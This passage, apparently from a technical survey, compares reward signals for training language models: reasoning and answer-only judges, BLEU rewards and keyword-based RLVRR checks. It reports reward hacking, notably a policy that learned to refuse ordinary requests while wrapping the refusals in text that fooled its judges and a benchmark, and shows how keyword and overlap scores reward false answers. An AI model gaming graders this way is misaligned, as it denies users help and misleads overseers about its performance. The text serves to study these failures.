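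The difference between the judges carried over to the policies when Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with each one. The policy's IFEval score fell from 84.8 to 83.7 with the judge rewarded only for its verdicts, and rose to 87.1 with the judge also rewarded for its critiques. IFEval does not use a judge, so a bias shared between the training judge and a benchmark judge cannot explain the result. The experiment did not include a judge that answers without reasoning, so it does not show whether reasoning helps.

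### Creative writing: answer-only judges come out ahead

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared the two kinds of judge on short stories. Their data came from LitBench, a collection of paired Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counts as the better one. The experiment had three stages:

1. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to name the better story without reasoning. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and it served as the gold evaluator.
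2. The gold evaluator labeled about 21,800 pairs, and the researchers trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. The answer-only judges imitated the labels. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for the right verdict.
3. Each judge supplied the preferences for training a policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The policies learned through online direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses verdicts without turning them into scores. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the trainer drops the pair. Otherwise it lowers the loss

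$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the story the judge preferred and $y^-$ the other one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but the place of the reward model's score is taken by how much more probable the policy now makes a story than the starting model did. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the starting model.

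On fixed pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. The 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement rose from 60.0% before training to 83.2% after.

Raychev and colleagues measured the policies by saving stories every 10 steps over about 460 steps and having the gold evaluator compare them. They converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. The table gives the peak rating with an answer-only judge minus the peak with a reasoning judge of the same size. The last column gives the win rate each gap implies.

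| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at the peak (95% interval) | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

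Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and in five the interval excludes zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the comparisons between stories. Each figure comes from a single training run per judge, so repeating the runs could change it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing 130 points on average by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With the same size of judge, larger policies peaked sooner, at around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

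Making the judge larger helped even when it was already bigger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge to 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Size helped less consistently with reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter one gave a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one. Weakening the pull toward the starting model also helped, and the smallest $\beta$ that Raychev and colleagues tried, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating.

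The policy could get high ratings while writing repetitive stories. When policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot opened with the same line. The gold evaluator compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot detect repetition across the whole set.

Raychev and colleagues also checked the result with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The judge preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). They call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which policy is better. But the Elo gaps in those settings imply win rates of 69% and 82% for the answer-only policy, while its win rates under the new judge were 42.5% and 62.5%. Both implied rates lie above the 95% interval for their setting, so at least part of the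 answer-only lead seems specific to the gold evaluator used to measure it.

### General instructions: reasoning judges and a misled gold evaluator

Liu and colleagues tested a broader range of requests. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which they chose partly because its reasoning is open to inspection. It graded about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and those grades trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to predict the grade. Reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, first imitated the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then went through GRPO with the reward

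$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

for a predicted grade $\hat{s}$ and a gold grade $s$, or −1 for an invalid answer. Being off by three points thus still earned 0.89. This second stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to below 1%.

The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, without a KL penalty. With answer-only judges, the policies' scores from the judge used in training climbed toward the maximum of 9, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

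With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the judge into grading it as excellent. They rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions several times to warn against this, without success.

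The behavior also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, used similar deception to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The two Qwen policies did not score as high.

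Several further experiments narrow down what made the gold score rise:

- **Distillation was necessary.** Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone produced the same collapse as answer-only judges.
- **Longer reasoning helped.** Judges that imitated brief reasoning, of about 43 tokens, led to more severe reward hacking than those that imitated about 200 tokens. Neither matched the judges that wrote about 980.
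- **Size still mattered.** A distilled reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters slowed the decline in the gold score but did not stop it.
- **Criteria were no substitute.** An answer-only judge that received lists of criteria from the gold evaluator still led to reward hacking.
- **Reasoning alone did little.** An untuned Qwen3 reasoning judge produced only a limited improvement in the gold score.

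### Whether the two experiments conflict

The results appear to be opposites, but the designs differ in several ways, two of which directly affect the comparison.

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short stories | General instructions |
| Gold evaluator | Answers at once | Reasons first |
| Training of the reasoning judges | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from the gold evaluator, then reinforcement learning |
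| Policy training | Online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps |
| Higher gold score with | Answer-only judges, usually | Reasoning judges |

The conflict shrinks when comparing judges trained the same way. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges learned from verdicts alone, and the judges that Liu and colleagues trained that way also did badly. Raychev and colleagues could not have distilled their gold evaluator's reasoning, because it produces none. They tried imitating the reasoning of an untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the resulting judge was only 64.7% accurate, and they chose reinforcement learning instead. Their experiment therefore did not include the type of judge that succeeded in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

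The second, more troubling difference is that the winning judges in each experiment worked like the gold evaluator. An answer-only evaluator favored policies from answer-only judges, and a reasoning evaluator favored policies from judges that had copied its reasoning. Those judges may also have shared the gold evaluator's mistakes, which the gold score does not reveal, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This clearly happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the text that fooled a small judge also fooled the large model it had learned from. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own result but did not test it. The weak result with the 235-billion-parameter judge is consistent with that possibility.

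The length of training may also matter. Liu and colleagues' policies had produced about 700,000 responses before the gold score rose sharply, even if the batch size of 1,024 counts single responses. A full run in the creative-writing experiment produced fewer than 180,000, so training may have ended before its policies could find anything as effective. A stronger pull toward the starting model is a less likely explanation for the difference, since a KL penalty did not help Liu and colleagues' policies.

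When Wang and colleagues used the judge's probability as the reward, removing the judge's reasoning changed the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.8% to 35.1% with the larger judge and from 31.4% to 32.4% with the smaller one. The effect was not consistent, although any benefit from the reasoning may have been lost because the probabilities were saturated.

So neither experiment shows which kind of judge leads to text that people would prefer. Liu and colleagues' most successful policy failed to be useful to the person asking, and their reasoning judges led to a form of reward hacking that the gold evaluator missed. To settle the question, researchers would need to train reasoning judges both ways on the same task, measure every policy with both kinds of gold evaluator, and have people read the results.

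### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

In both experiments, however, a judge's accuracy on fixed data was a poor guide to its value in training, as earlier work had found for scalar reward models. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold evaluator on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge scored 87.8, or 89.7 with lists of criteria, and the policies trained with it collapsed. Policies trained with the distilled 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which scored 85.9, achieved some of the highest gold scores.

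Raychev and colleagues found the same thing when they compared versions of a single judge. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at intervals during its training and trained a policy with each version. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% at step 250 to 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 version produced the better policy.

Their analysis of the DPO loss helps explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in square brackets in the loss above, for a pair with the correct label. If the judge gets the pair wrong, the loss changes from $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ to $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and the gradient changes by

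$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

The effect of a mistake therefore depends on the pair, because $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ points in a different direction for different stories.

At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero and a correct label contributes a gradient of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\nabla_\theta\Delta$. If a judge mislabels 20% of pairs at random, the average becomes $-0.3\,\beta\nabla_\theta\Delta$, so the policy learns in the right direction at 60% of the speed it would with correct labels. A second judge might be wrong on only 5% of pairs, but always in favor of stories with a dramatic opening line. Its errors all push the policy toward such openings, and they become more frequent as the policy writes more of them. The second judge may well train a worse policy than the first, even though it is more accurate on the test set.

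The judge also affects which pairs are used for training, because Raychev and colleagues drop pairs with contradictory verdicts. Two judges with equal accuracy can therefore leave the policy with different stories to learn from. The policy's own stories also become less like the human-written ones used to measure the judge's accuracy. Raychev and colleagues did not measure how much each effect contributed because they had not kept the necessary data on individual pairs.

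## Rewarding word overlap with a reference answer

A short program can score a response by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference answer, without using a neural network. The best-known formula is BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"), which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Bleu* (2002). In a 2025 experiment, small models trained with BLEU as the reward did almost as well as those trained with a scalar reward model, although researchers had long considered BLEU unsuitable for open-ended text.

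### The BLEU formula

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from 1 to 4. For each $n$, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in a reference answer:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(\operatorname{count}(g,y),\ \max_{y^*\in R}\operatorname{count}(g,y^*)\big)}{\sum_{g}\operatorname{count}(g,y)}$$

$y$ is the response, $R$ is the set of references, and $g$ runs over the different n-grams in the response. The minimum "clips" the count, so repeating a word more often than any reference does earns no more credit. The reference about the sky contains "blue" twice, so a response of "blue blue blue blue" gets credit for two of its four words.

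Precision alone would favor fragments. "The sky looks blue" matches the reference perfectly for every $n$, although it explains nothing. BLEU therefore multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |y| > r\\ e^{\,1-r/|y|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $r$ the length of the reference closest to it in length. With four words against fourteen, the fragment drops from 1 to 0.08. Long responses need no separate penalty because every unmatched word lowers the precision. A response that contains the whole reference plus an equal amount of other text scores at most about one half.

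These are the counts for the two responses to "Why is the sky blue?", ignoring case and punctuation:

| | Response A (true paraphrase) | Response B (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 8 of 11 | 14 of 16 |
| Matching runs of two | 5 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
| Matching runs of three | 2 of 9 | 10 of 14 |
| Matching runs of four | 1 of 8 | 9 of 13 |
| Geometric mean | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.76 | 1 |
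| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.77 |

The false response scores much higher than the paraphrase. Inserting "do not" adds two unmatched words and breaks a few longer runs of matching words, while the paraphrase loses credit for changing the word order and even for using "scattered" instead of "scatter".

More references raise the paraphrase's score. If the set also contains "The sky is blue because blue light is scattered more than red light by air molecules," Response A matches on all eleven words and on more of the longer runs of words, and its score rises to 0.44. Response B stays at 0.77 because neither reference contains "do not".

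BLEU was designed to score many sentences together, not one at a time. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, describes pooling word-overlap counts across sentences and reports a correlation with human judgments of 0.99 for Chinese–English translation and 0.98 for Arabic–English. Errors on individual sentences can largely cancel out in the pooled score, but a reinforcement-learning reward has to score each response separately.

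### Earlier training on overlap scores

Translation researchers were training models on BLEU long before the current methods existed. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) optimized translation models directly for evaluation metrics and got better results than with ordinary training. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised an English–French system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but human raters saw almost no improvement. The raters compared only 500 examples and the BLEU gain was small, so they could have missed a real difference.

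The risks were clearer in summarization, where the usual metric is ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference a summary recovers. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries, which often ended in truncated sentences. Mixing the reward with the ordinary training loss fixed the problem. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) offers an explanation based on 2,500 summaries with human ratings. ROUGE ranks whole summarization systems well but is a poor guide to which individual summaries people like.

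The metric can also fall while the text improves. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) reports that training translation models on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to the reference, lowered BLEU for Japanese–English from 28.81 to 20.75. Human evaluation nevertheless showed that the models trained on BLEURT left out less of the meaning.

Weak starting models were another obstacle. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the policy already produces, and *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that the translation models of the time put so much probability on a few outputs that they rarely produced better ones.

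### Agreement with human votes

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) revisited the idea with modern language models. The researchers first tested whether BLEU scores match human preferences. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two responses and a user's vote for one of them, excluding ties. They scored both responses against reference answers written by several language models, then checked whether the response with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had chosen.

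| How the winner is chosen | Agreement with the vote |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Scalar reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Scalar reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% (or 75.6%) |

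The last row has two figures because Chang and colleagues give 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% where they describe the experiment, without explaining the difference. The higher figure is probably safer to use because it appears beside the 8-billion-parameter model's result, but the published text isn't enough to confirm it. BLEU is 1.4 or 3.4 points below the larger model, depending on which figure is correct, and each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

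The length baseline is a better starting point for comparison, since it ignores meaning and still gets 65.1%. BLEU with five references closes nearly four-fifths of the gap between that baseline and the 8-billion-parameter reward model. That is impressive for a measure of word overlap, but both reward models are Skywork models that predate the careful data curation of Skywork-Reward-V2, so BLEU was not compared with the best reward models of 2025.

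A strong model does not necessarily write useful references. Gemini 2.5 Pro topped the Chatbot Arena ranking, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, BLEU tended to agree less with the votes as this difference in length grew (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that the growing number of unmatched n-grams obscures the useful ones.

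The brevity penalty probably contributes as well. If the reference has 450 words and the two responses have 100 and 110, BLEU multiplies their scores by 0.030 and 0.045. This gives the longer response a 50% advantage whatever it contains, so ranking by BLEU is close to ranking by length.

### Why counting words can rank long answers

The sky example is a worst case because Response B copies the reference and negates it. A policy has no access to the reference, so it is unlikely to write a near-copy with "do not" inserted. Two independently written 200-word answers usually differ in many ways. One may be in the wrong language or format, go off topic, or leave out relevant names and numbers, and each of these failures reduces its word overlap with the reference.

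Chang and colleagues show this with a request for the world's population in 2000, to be answered in both Ukrainian and English. The response people preferred scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the preferred response had a heading for each language and the correct figure of 6.1 billion.

Both scores are low, which is normal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends against BLEU when there is only one reference and many possible answers, because even excellent responses often score near zero. GRPO can still learn from low scores because it uses only their relative spacing, but this also magnifies chance differences, such as one response happening to share a few more common phrases with the reference.

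If such accidents vary from prompt to prompt, they slow training without pushing the policy in any consistent direction, like the randomly mislabeled pairs in the earlier DPO example. BLEU does consistently favor text that matches the references' length, wording and format. A policy that learns these biases becomes more like the references, which is an improvement as long as the references are better than what the policy writes.

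The reasoning fails when a small part of the answer decides whether it is right. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word answer that otherwise matches the reference exactly lowers BLEU by only about 1.3%, even if that word is the date the user asked for. In mathematics, BLEU can also mark down a correct answer, because "1/2" and "0.5" are equal but don't match. On a larger set of 18,219 votes, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning.

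### Training on BLEU

For the training experiment, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts with answers. Most of these 50,000 prompts were writing tasks. People wrote 45% of the reference answers, and language models wrote the rest. The untrained policy answered every prompt, and the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

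They trained three models with GRPO for one pass over these prompts, sampling eight responses of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. They had first fine-tuned the Llama model on the reference answers in the full pool so that it could answer chat prompts. For comparison, they ran training with two other rewards, the 8-billion-parameter reward model's score and a random number between 0 and 1, and also ran supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers.

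The table gives the average over MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench, a set of 1,024 complex requests from real users. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge throughout.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
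| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Scalar reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developers' own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward produced 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model, 61% on the smaller one, and slightly more than 100% on Llama. The gap on the larger Qwen model comes entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. On the other three benchmarks, the two policies scored within 0.6 points of each other.

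The order also reversed in a smaller run with the 1,000 hardest prompts, where BLEU averaged 45.3 and the reward model 44.1. Differences of about a point in these tables probably mean little. A later study got weaker results with BLEU as the reward.

The random reward was a necessary control because earlier work had found that Qwen models specialized in mathematics improve even when the reward is random. Here it barely helped the larger model and harmed the smaller one, so the policies learned something from BLEU. Chang and colleagues did not report a control that rewarded only similar length and formatting, so it is unclear how much of this learning depended on the words.

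Fine-tuning for 1,250 steps, the same number as GRPO, beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair, but the result leaves open whether a developer who has reference answers gains anything by using them for a BLEU reward instead of training the model to imitate them.

The judge may be biased toward both methods. Some of the references came from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the judge is also an OpenAI model, so a policy that learns the style of those references could score higher without giving better answers.

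### Which prompts and references work

The results of training with BLEU as the reward depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Trained on sets of 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 with the hardest set, 40.7 with a random set, 38.8 with a medium-difficulty set and 33.4 with the easiest. The starting model averaged 34.3, so training on the easiest set lowered the score, although Chang and colleagues write that training helped in every case.

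A likely reason is that the starting model failed outright on many of the hard prompts. When asked for four headlines about renewable energy, it produced a programming exercise with some Korean text. BLEU easily distinguishes such a response from an attempt at headlines. On easy prompts, all eight responses may already resemble the reference, so chance has more influence on which one scores highest. With the reward model, the choice of prompts mattered less for the Qwen policies, which did about as well with the prompts it had scored as hardest. The Llama policy did worse with them, falling from 31.6 to 27.8.

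Replacing the references had a similar effect on the 1,000 hardest prompts:

| References | Average |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3's own | 45.3 |
| Tulu 3's and four language models' together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model supplied references almost as useful as Claude's, while Gemini's produced practically no improvement. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, more than the policy was allowed to write during training, so the policy often could not avoid the brevity penalty. BLEU's agreement with human votes predicted these results only weakly, with a correlation of 0.34 across the five language models, which could easily be chance with so few data points.

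A combination of BLEU and the reward model agreed with human votes better than either did alone, but the policy trained on it averaged 43.9, no better than policies trained on either one alone. As with the scalar reward models and judges discussed earlier, higher accuracy on fixed responses did not lead to a better policy.

Other overlap measures had mixed results. BERTScore, which compares the internal representations of words and so can recognize synonyms, averaged 44.2, and a mix of BLEU and ROUGE averaged 41.6. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR and three forms of ROUGE as rewards for spoken question answering. Training on each measure gave the best score on that measure, usually at the expense of the others, and training on BLEU gave the best average. By contrast, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training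 in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports that people preferred policies trained with a learned comparison to the reference answer over policies trained with traditional metrics.

### Human preference, facts and creativity

Two of Chang's co-authors, who had not set up the task, compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen policies without knowing which reward had produced which answer. They judged the BLEU policy's answer better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

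Both annotators had a clear preference in only 63 of the 120 cases, so at least 57 of their 240 judgments were ties. The BLEU policy therefore had at most 87 outright wins, against 96 for the reward-model policy. This supports the claim that the two are comparable, but it is no evidence that people preferred the BLEU policy's outputs.

BLEU did better on factual accuracy, which Chang and colleagues measured with VeriScore. VeriScore extracts the checkable claims from an answer and searches the web for support. Its main score combines the share of claims that have support with whether there are enough of them.

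| Question set | Fine-tuning (one pass) | Scalar reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU policy also had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. On FreshQA, 63.9% of its claims were supported, against 56.0% for the reward-model policy, whose answers were almost twice as long. This may be because a reference can contain facts that the reward model never learned. But VeriScore does not check whether an answer addresses the question, and many errors remained. When asked about the world's oldest living person, all three policies named Kane Tanaka, and each gave a different wrong date of birth for her.

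Using BLEU as the reward did not consistently lower scores on WildBench's creative tasks compared with using a reward model, even though creative requests ought to be especially hard for BLEU. With the larger Qwen model, the BLEU policy scored 66.7 and the reward-model policy 67.2. The BLEU policy was 3.1 points behind with the smaller Qwen model and 3.1 points ahead with Llama. These scores do not measure variety across answers. Lack of variety was a separate problem in the short-story experiment, where the openings were repetitive.

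### Signs of gaming

The clearest oddity in the trained models' answers was the opening word. After training on BLEU, 51.6% of the smaller Qwen model's answers and 27.1% of the larger one's began with "Certainly!". After training with the reward model, 70.6% and 35.2% began with "Sure!". Before training, the models rarely used either word.

Chang and colleagues doubt that this was reward hacking, because "Certainly!" appears in fewer than 1% of the training references and so rarely produces a match. They think GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen. BLEU also barely penalizes the habit, since one unmatched word hardly lowers a long answer's score.

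The reward-model policies used markdown in 85% to 91% of their answers, and the BLEU policies in 62% to 71%. The BLEU policies repeated themselves more, with repetition rates of 15.5% to 19.5%, compared with 13.2% to 16.0% for the reward-model policies. Neither pattern resembles the deceptive refusals that fooled the reasoning judges. But a BLEU run produced only 40,000 responses, far fewer than the policies in the reasoning-judge experiment wrote before their gold scores rose sharply, so a policy may still find ways to exploit BLEU in longer training.

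## Rewarding checks extracted from a reference answer

BLEU weights every word of a response equally, so a wrong date lowers a long answer's score no more than an unmatched filler word does. A developer who has a reference answer can instead decide in advance which parts of it matter and reward the policy only for those. Jiang and colleagues do this with RLVRR ("reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards"). Before training, a language model turns each reference into keyword lists and a few small programs. During training, ordinary code applies them to the responses.

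RLVRR beat a strong scalar reward model in all five of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, by 1.9 to 2.7 points on an average of five benchmarks. Its score resists keyword stuffing, but it cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one that uses the same keywords in the same order.

### From a reference to a list of checks

The preparation has four steps, and GPT-4o-mini does the first three:

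1. It reads the prompt alone and lists the *key points* that an answer has to address.
2. It reads the reference answer and picks out keywords for each key point. Each keyword has one or two words and stands for a fact, concept or name that a good answer should contain.
3. It reads the reference again and writes three to six short Python functions. Each one tests a feature of presentation, such as the word count, the number of paragraphs or the use of headings, and returns true or false. Each function also gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
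4. A program runs the checks on the reference itself and filters out cases in which it scores below 0.7.

The filter in the last step is a sensible precaution, since it can catch faulty style code and keywords that the language model made up. But it can't detect keywords that fail to capture the key point. The program compares the reference with itself, so the reference always gets full marks for a key point if it contains any of that point's keywords.

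The content score uses only the keywords, which on average make up about 15% of the reference. Jiang and colleagues used three references per prompt. Because the key points come from the prompt alone, the keyword lists from the three references are organized by the same points. GPT-4o-mini wrote the style functions only once per prompt, so they reflect the presentation of a single reference.

When a response arrives, the program searches it for the keywords of key point $m$ and records every match in order of appearance, including repeats. This gives a sequence $K_y^m$ for the response $y$, and the same search gives $K_z^m$ for the reference $z$. The program then finds their *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of keywords that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The content score divides its length by the length of the longer sequence and averages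 over the $M$ key points:

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\operatorname{len}\big(\operatorname{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\operatorname{len}(K_z^m),\ \operatorname{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

With several references, each key point gets the highest of its scores. The style score adds up the weights $w_n$ of the functions that the response passes, and the reward is the plain average of the two:

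$$r_s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n c_n(y), \qquad r = \frac{r_c + r_s}{2}$$

where $c_n(y)$ is 1 if the response passes function $n$ and 0 if it fails. No language model runs at this stage, and the checks add less than 1% to the training time.

### The keywords in the sky example

The reference answer to "Why is the sky blue?" was "Air molecules scatter blue light more than red light, so the sky looks blue." Suppose it has one key point, with the keywords "air molecules", "scatter", "blue light" and "red light".

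Response A, the correct paraphrase, was "Blue light is scattered by air molecules more than red light." It contains all four keywords, but "blue light" and "air molecules" are swapped. At most two keywords are in the same order as in the reference (for example, "air molecules" and "red light"), so A scores 2/4. Response B, which says that air molecules do *not* scatter blue light more than red light, has all four keywords in the reference's order and scores 4/4.

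| Text | Matches | Longest common subsequence | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (true paraphrase) | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Response B (false) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The four keywords as a bare list, in order | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The same list three times over | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |

The bottom row shows that the formula penalizes padding. Repeating the list adds nothing to the common subsequence but triples the length of the response's own sequence, so the score falls to a third. The formula does not penalize the "do not" in Response B, because those words are not keywords. Replacing "more" with "less" in the reference would also reverse its meaning and leave the score at 1.

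Two features of the method reduce the penalty on the paraphrase. First, the method scores each key point separately, so order counts only within a point. If "air molecules" and "scatter" belonged to one key point and "blue light" and "red light" to another, A would score 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.75. Second, the method uses several references. Adding "The sky is blue because blue light is scattered more than red light by air molecules" puts three of A's keywords in a matching order, which also raises its score from 0.5 to 0.75. Response B keeps its full score in both cases.

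### What style checks can repair

The bare list of keywords doesn't look like the reference, so the style checks may catch it. Suppose GPT-4o-mini wrote three style-check functions for this reference. The first requires a word count within 30% of the reference's 14 words (weight 0.5), the second requires a single paragraph (0.3), and the third requires no markdown formatting (0.2).

| Text | Words | Style score | Content score | Reward |
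|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Response B | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bare list | 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| List three times over | 21 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The list loses half its style score for being too short and now ties with the correct paraphrase. Five words of filler would make it long enough to earn a perfect reward again. "Air molecules scatter blue light red light in the sky above us" passes every check, although it isn't a grammatical sentence.

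Better style functions could close some of these gaps, for instance by requiring full sentences. They cannot help with Response B, because it has the same form as the reference, and the instructions to GPT-4o-mini exclude factual content and correctness from the style checks. Whether RLVRR makes a policy more truthful therefore depends on the kind of false answers the policy tends to write. If they usually lack the right names and numbers, the keywords will separate them from true ones.

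An example from Jiang and colleagues favors RLVRR but also shows a weakness of keyword checks. They asked four of their trained models whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name. The RLVRR policy and a model fine-tuned on the references correctly answered that it became Meta Platforms in October 2021. The policies trained with BLEU and with the scalar reward model both said no. But the reward-model policy's false answer mentions October 2021, rebranding and Meta while claiming that the change "did not materialize", so a keyword check would have given it considerable credit. One chosen example also doesn't show that RLVRR improves factual accuracy in general, which would take a test like the VeriScore evaluation of the BLEU policies.

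### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to a public set of 100,000 open-ended prompts. They used 10,000 of these prompts for reinforcement learning with GRPO, making one pass and sampling eight responses per prompt, each up to 1,024 tokens long. Each run therefore produced 80,000 responses, twice as many as in the BLEU experiment. The Qwen2.5 policies, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, started as base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The Llama policy, with 8 billion parameters, started from its developers' chat version.

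For comparison, they trained the same models with several other rewards:

- a random number between 0 and 1
- BLEU, following Chang and colleagues
- the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model, which led the RewardBench ranking at the time
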